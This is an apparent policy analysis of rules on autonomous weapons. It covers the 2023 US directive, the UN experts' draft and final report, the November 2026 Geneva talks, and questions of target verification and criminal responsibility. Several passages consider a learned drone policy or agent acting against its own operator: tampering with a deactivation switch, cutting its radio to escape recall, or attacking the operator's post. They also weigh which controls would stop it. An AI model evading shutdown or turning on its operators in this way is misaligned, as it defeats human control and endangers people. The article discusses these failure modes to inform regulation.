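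A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get the operator's consent before continuing. A drone may therefore attack within those limits without contacting anyone, but it needs consent to go beyond them and must stop if jamming blocks the request.

The 2012 version also warned about loss of control, but only "to unauthorized parties" such as hackers. The 2023 version likewise requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering. Neither was written to address a learned policy that works against its own operator. The 2023 version requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon, which would help against such a policy if engineers ensured that it could not interfere with the switch.

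The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages less human involvement. According to NDTV, it warns that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. The directive requires only "appropriate" judgment, so the Pentagon could make much of this change without amending it.

### Ukraine, Britain and the AI companies

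Ukraine's stated rule is stricter because it requires a human operator to make the final decision on each target. Under it, a crew could not let a drone hunt trucks on its own, but an American crew could if the drone had passed its reviews. Ukraine has made exceptions, including the reported test near Bakhmut and a later one in occupied Crimea. At the UN talks in November, it was still among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

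Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* relays that report in one line without details, so it is weak evidence of the government's plans. The government might be able to relax its practice without changing the policy's wording, since officials could argue that choosing the area and the type of target is enough involvement in some contexts.

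AI companies can restrict what armed forces do with their models. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. When Anthropic kept its terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

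OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The published part forbids using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit may be weaker than it sounds, because the directive requires human judgment but not always human control. It could also cover fewer cases if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. Anthropic's refusal did not depend on what the Pentagon's policy required.

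Such contracts affect planning agents more than they affect drones. The small classifiers that most attack drones use to recognise vehicles do not come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and anyone can run a downloaded model without signing a contract. Anthropic could ban the Russian developers who used Claude to write swarm software, but it could not take back the code they already had.

### The text that 128 states agreed

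Campaigners and many governments want rules that guarantee "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters usually mean that a person understands the weapon, can foresee its effects where it is used, and can step in if something goes wrong. The United States prefers "human judgment". The difference matters most after launch. A commander who carefully chooses a drone's search area has exercised judgment but loses control of the drone if jamming cuts the link.

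A UN group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years looking for a compromise. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts adopted their final report overnight on 4–5 September 2026, after governments had removed or softened several provisions. The draft is therefore a good guide to the group's approach, but not to the final report's exact wording.

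The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The definition covers a weapon even if a person set the target's parameters, and the chair confirmed that this is also true of the final version, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia's Molniya drone would therefore be an autonomous weapon if its software could pick out a propane tank, even though its crew had set it to look for one.

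Most of the draft's prohibitions repeat existing law. They forbid attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. Another prohibition, more specific to autonomous weapons, bars armies from using them if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires in the circumstances.

The draft then lists measures that states "should" take:

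- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters by itself, including through learning during the mission
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

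The limits on time and place could save lives by reducing the number of civilian vehicles a drone wrongly flags as targets. Suppose 60 civilian vehicles an hour enter a drone's search area, and its classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of them. The drone will flag an average of 0.2 in a ten-minute search and 3.6 in a three-hour search. If the traffic is spread evenly, doubling the radius of the area quadruples both figures. A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage when the classifier is much worse than expected, but it doesn't improve the classifier.

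However, the draft gives no numbers, so one army could limit a search to ten minutes and another to ten hours, and both could claim to have limited the duration.

### What governments removed in September

The United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version omits references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It refers only to the law of war, whereas earlier versions included all international law. It still requires human control and judgment to comply with the law of war.

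The final report is a weaker safeguard against misclassification than the chair's June draft because it no longer requires reliability and traceability. The draft required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). An army might have met the traceability requirement by recording what a drone detected and why it attacked. When presenting the final report, the chair said it still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That requirement could justify testing similar to what the draft would have called for, but it leaves more for each government to decide.

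Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law of war, with small exceptions for training and countermeasures. The chair later removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing. Armenia also wanted the text to address the risk of such weapons being transferred to others, for example by diversion. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because they thought it sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would dilute existing duties, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

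Removing design from the text is a particular problem for learned weapons. By the time a commander uses a drone, engineers have chosen its reward or training images, frozen its model and decided whether a lock can stop it firing. A rule about use can stop the commander from launching a badly designed drone only if the commander knows about the fault. Legal reviews, which remain in the text, give governments a chance to find the fault earlier.

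Turkey put its interpretation on the record before the text was final. It said that "must" reflected only obligations each state already had, and that human control did not mean constant direct control in every phase of use. It also understood the rule on mission parameters to permit functions that a person had authorised in advance, including navigation and self-protection. That is reasonable for navigation, but a self-protection function that can fire is more dangerous, because the weapon might treat a friendly aircraft or jammer as a threat without changing its mission parameters.

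### The November Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. That is a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

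Russia delayed the first day of the UN talks by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The negotiators agreed on two years instead. A group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker word, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates as "develop".

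Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in an October vote in a General Assembly committee, which did not require consensus.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient (Al-Monitor, 2026). They prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States wanted flexibility in how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could do less harm than the alternatives.

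Better guidance can spare bystanders if the crew has chosen the right target. But this depends on how well the weapons work, and Rob Lee has reported that Russia's AI-equipped drones still make many recognition errors. If each state decided for itself whether to keep human control, the states with the strongest military reasons to give it up would be free to do so.

Austria replied that different national interpretations could undermine the law and that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that armies may come to depend on these weapons before any rules exist. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told KPBS that criminals and other private groups could easily buy or build some of these weapons.

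China and Britain both wanted work to continue within the convention. China favoured developing rules through a mandate that every member could accept, while Britain emphasised broad support and military and technical expertise. Neither demanded a binding treaty in its statement at the preparatory meeting.

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricting all others. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds objects to letting an algorithm determine who lives or dies, and says better technology can't fix that. The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses a practical problem, so a more reliable weapon could comply with it.

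The drones near Bakhmut reportedly killed soldiers after searching for anything their software recognised. A ban on targeting people would apply to them if their target profile included people. It would not apply to the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, whose reported target was a propane tank, and it would not protect the driver of a truck that a drone was allowed to attack. To prevent the Zaporizhzhia attack, a treaty would need the ICRC's other proposals, which restrict where and in what situations armies may use autonomous weapons against objects.

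A binding treaty would still apply only to states that joined it, and Russia could refuse. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because the same drone can run software that leaves the choice of target to a pilot or software that selects targets itself. The agreement in November does not settle how to verify compliance.

### Which failures do the rules address?

The American directive and the December draft deal with many of the same failures, but their protections differ in important ways.

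| Failure | Most useful provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Draft: no use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | How many wrong targets are too many |
| Guidance error | Directive: realistic tests before use | Whether the route may cross a city |
| Loss of contact | Directive: stop at the planned limits unless an operator agrees to continue | Whom the weapon may attack inside those limits |
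| Deception | Directive: tests against an enemy who adapts | Tricks that the testers did not think of |
| Hasty approval | Draft: measures against automation bias | Target lists for ordinary weapons |
| Agent acting against its operator | Draft: people can deactivate the weapon, or it can shut itself down | Whether the learned software can interfere |

A limit on error rates would be difficult to write, because the share of a classifier's targets that are wrong depends on how common real targets are in the search area. A rule would have to limit that share in the place where the army means to use the weapon, and someone would have to estimate the number of civilian vehicles there. The December draft requires people to anticipate the effects, which suggests making this calculation, but a government could comply with a much rougher judgment.

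The December draft calls for realistic simulations in testing but does not mention decoys, altered vehicles or other deliberate deception. A weapon could pass such a simulation and then fail against an enemy that had repainted its trucks. The American directive is better on this point because it requires tests against countermeasures. Those tests need people who are trying to defeat the weapon, as planned in DARPA's SABER programme.

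The area limit protects against guidance errors only if it covers the route as well as the target. A drone could keep its search within the grounds of an isolated fuel depot and still crash into a house on the way there. Engineers could reduce this risk, without needing the drone to recognise civilians, by planning a route over empty ground and arming the warhead only near the depot.

The draft lets states choose between a weapon that people can deactivate and one that shuts itself down. A drone with no radio could therefore comply by carrying a timer that disarms its warhead after 20 minutes. The timer would not stop a bad attack before then, but it would work under jamming. It would also stop a learned policy that had cut its radio link to escape a recall, which a remote stop command could not do, as long as the policy could not reset the timer.

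The rule against changing mission parameters would forbid a drone from adding its operator's post to its list of targets. But a learned policy that can release weapons at any coordinates could attack the post without changing the list, and a language-model agent could misinterpret its instructions without altering them. Engineers would need to enforce the parameters with separate hardware or software, which neither the directive nor the draft explicitly requires.

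The largest omission concerns strikes that people approve on software's recommendation. The December draft asks states to reduce automation bias, but only for weapons that select targets themselves. That measure would not cover Lavender and Maven, which recommended targets to people. Only the existing law of war covers those strikes. CSIS discusses treating the whole sequence from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system, which could bring target-recommendation software under the directive. The definition the UN experts agreed on, however, still depends on what the weapon can do without an operator.

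### Who verifies a target that nobody has chosen?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari (2026) argues that this duty concerns the particular object an army is about to attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are legitimate targets in general does not show that the vehicle in front of the drone is a launcher rather than a civilian van.

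In this account, verification has four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such an object, and confirming that this is the object the weapon will strike. People can do all four before launch if a person picks the target, but if the weapon picks it, the last part has to happen after launch. For example, people decided that enemy radars were legitimate targets for Israel's Harpy drone, but the drone confirms the particular radar by matching its signal against a stored library, and breaks off the attack if the signal stops.

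The ICRC wants people to make every legal judgment. Because nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, it treats activation as the start of the attack and says the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful. Sari objects that the user can't verify a target the weapon hasn't found yet. The ICRC also insists that attackers keep checking their information during an attack, but after activation only the machine can do this.

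That difficulty is real, but it doesn't show that a machine's check is good enough, since a van can look like a target whatever its use. The Lieber Institute article sets out three ways to handle the judgments that remain after launch. The weapon can return the decision to a person, make the judgment itself, or break off the attack whenever it would need a judgment it can't make. Sari accepts that current systems can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Returning the decision to a person takes time, so breaking off is the most practical option under jamming. It would also make the weapon useless in many towns, and armies would have to accept that to comply.

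The ICRC's approach works best where the user can keep uncertainty low. If scouts have confirmed that every vehicle in a closed military depot is a legitimate target, it hardly matters which one the drone strikes. On a public road, new vehicles arrive after launch, and the user cannot reliably assess them when activating the drone.

### Responsibility for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law has a gap when nobody can observe what a weapon does. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a prosecutor may be unable to convict a commander whose drone loses contact and then unforeseeably kills people. The experts' report covers human control before and during deployment, but once jamming cuts the link, only the choices people made before launch can be judged. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

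The opposing view is that those earlier choices are enough. Hinds told KPBS that commanders remain responsible for the lawful use of force, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The December draft affirms the same principle for states and individuals. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that American policy requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

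In the Zaporizhzhia attack, people reportedly chose the petrol station and left only the choice of tank to the software. Because the station was a fixed target, most of the legally relevant facts were available before launch. Planners could ask whether its fuel served the Ukrainian army, who lived nearby and what a propane explosion would do. If the station was a civilian object, the attack was unlawful whichever tank the drone picked. If it was a military objective, the planners still had to weigh the expected civilian harm, and the drone's choice between two tanks at the same station would have made little difference to that assessment.

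The drone never reached a tank, which makes the criminal case harder. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone knew it would hit that particular wall. But under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, even without intending to kill particular people. The case would depend on what the planners knew about the drone's navigation and the apartment buildings along its route.

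A drone that hunts trucks on a public road is a better example of the gap, because its crew can't examine the vehicle in advance. But a commander who has seen tests in which half the targets were wrong can't plausibly call the next wrong strike unforeseeable. If the tests were sound and the drone struck a civilian vehicle unlike any in them, there may be no crime. The same could be true of a shell with a hidden manufacturing fault. Autonomy makes such cases more likely because it adds new ways for a weapon to fail after the last human decision.

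A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, so a victim's claim against Russia would not depend on finding one soldier who intended the deaths. Collecting compensation from a state at war can still be difficult, and holding the state liable does not punish the person who approved a reckless launch.

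Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that make them. Company liability could cover decisions that a drone crew never sees, such as leaving civilian cars out of the training images. It would be less fair to the maker of a general-purpose chip that someone resold. In either case, a court would need evidence of what the drone detected and which software version it was running.
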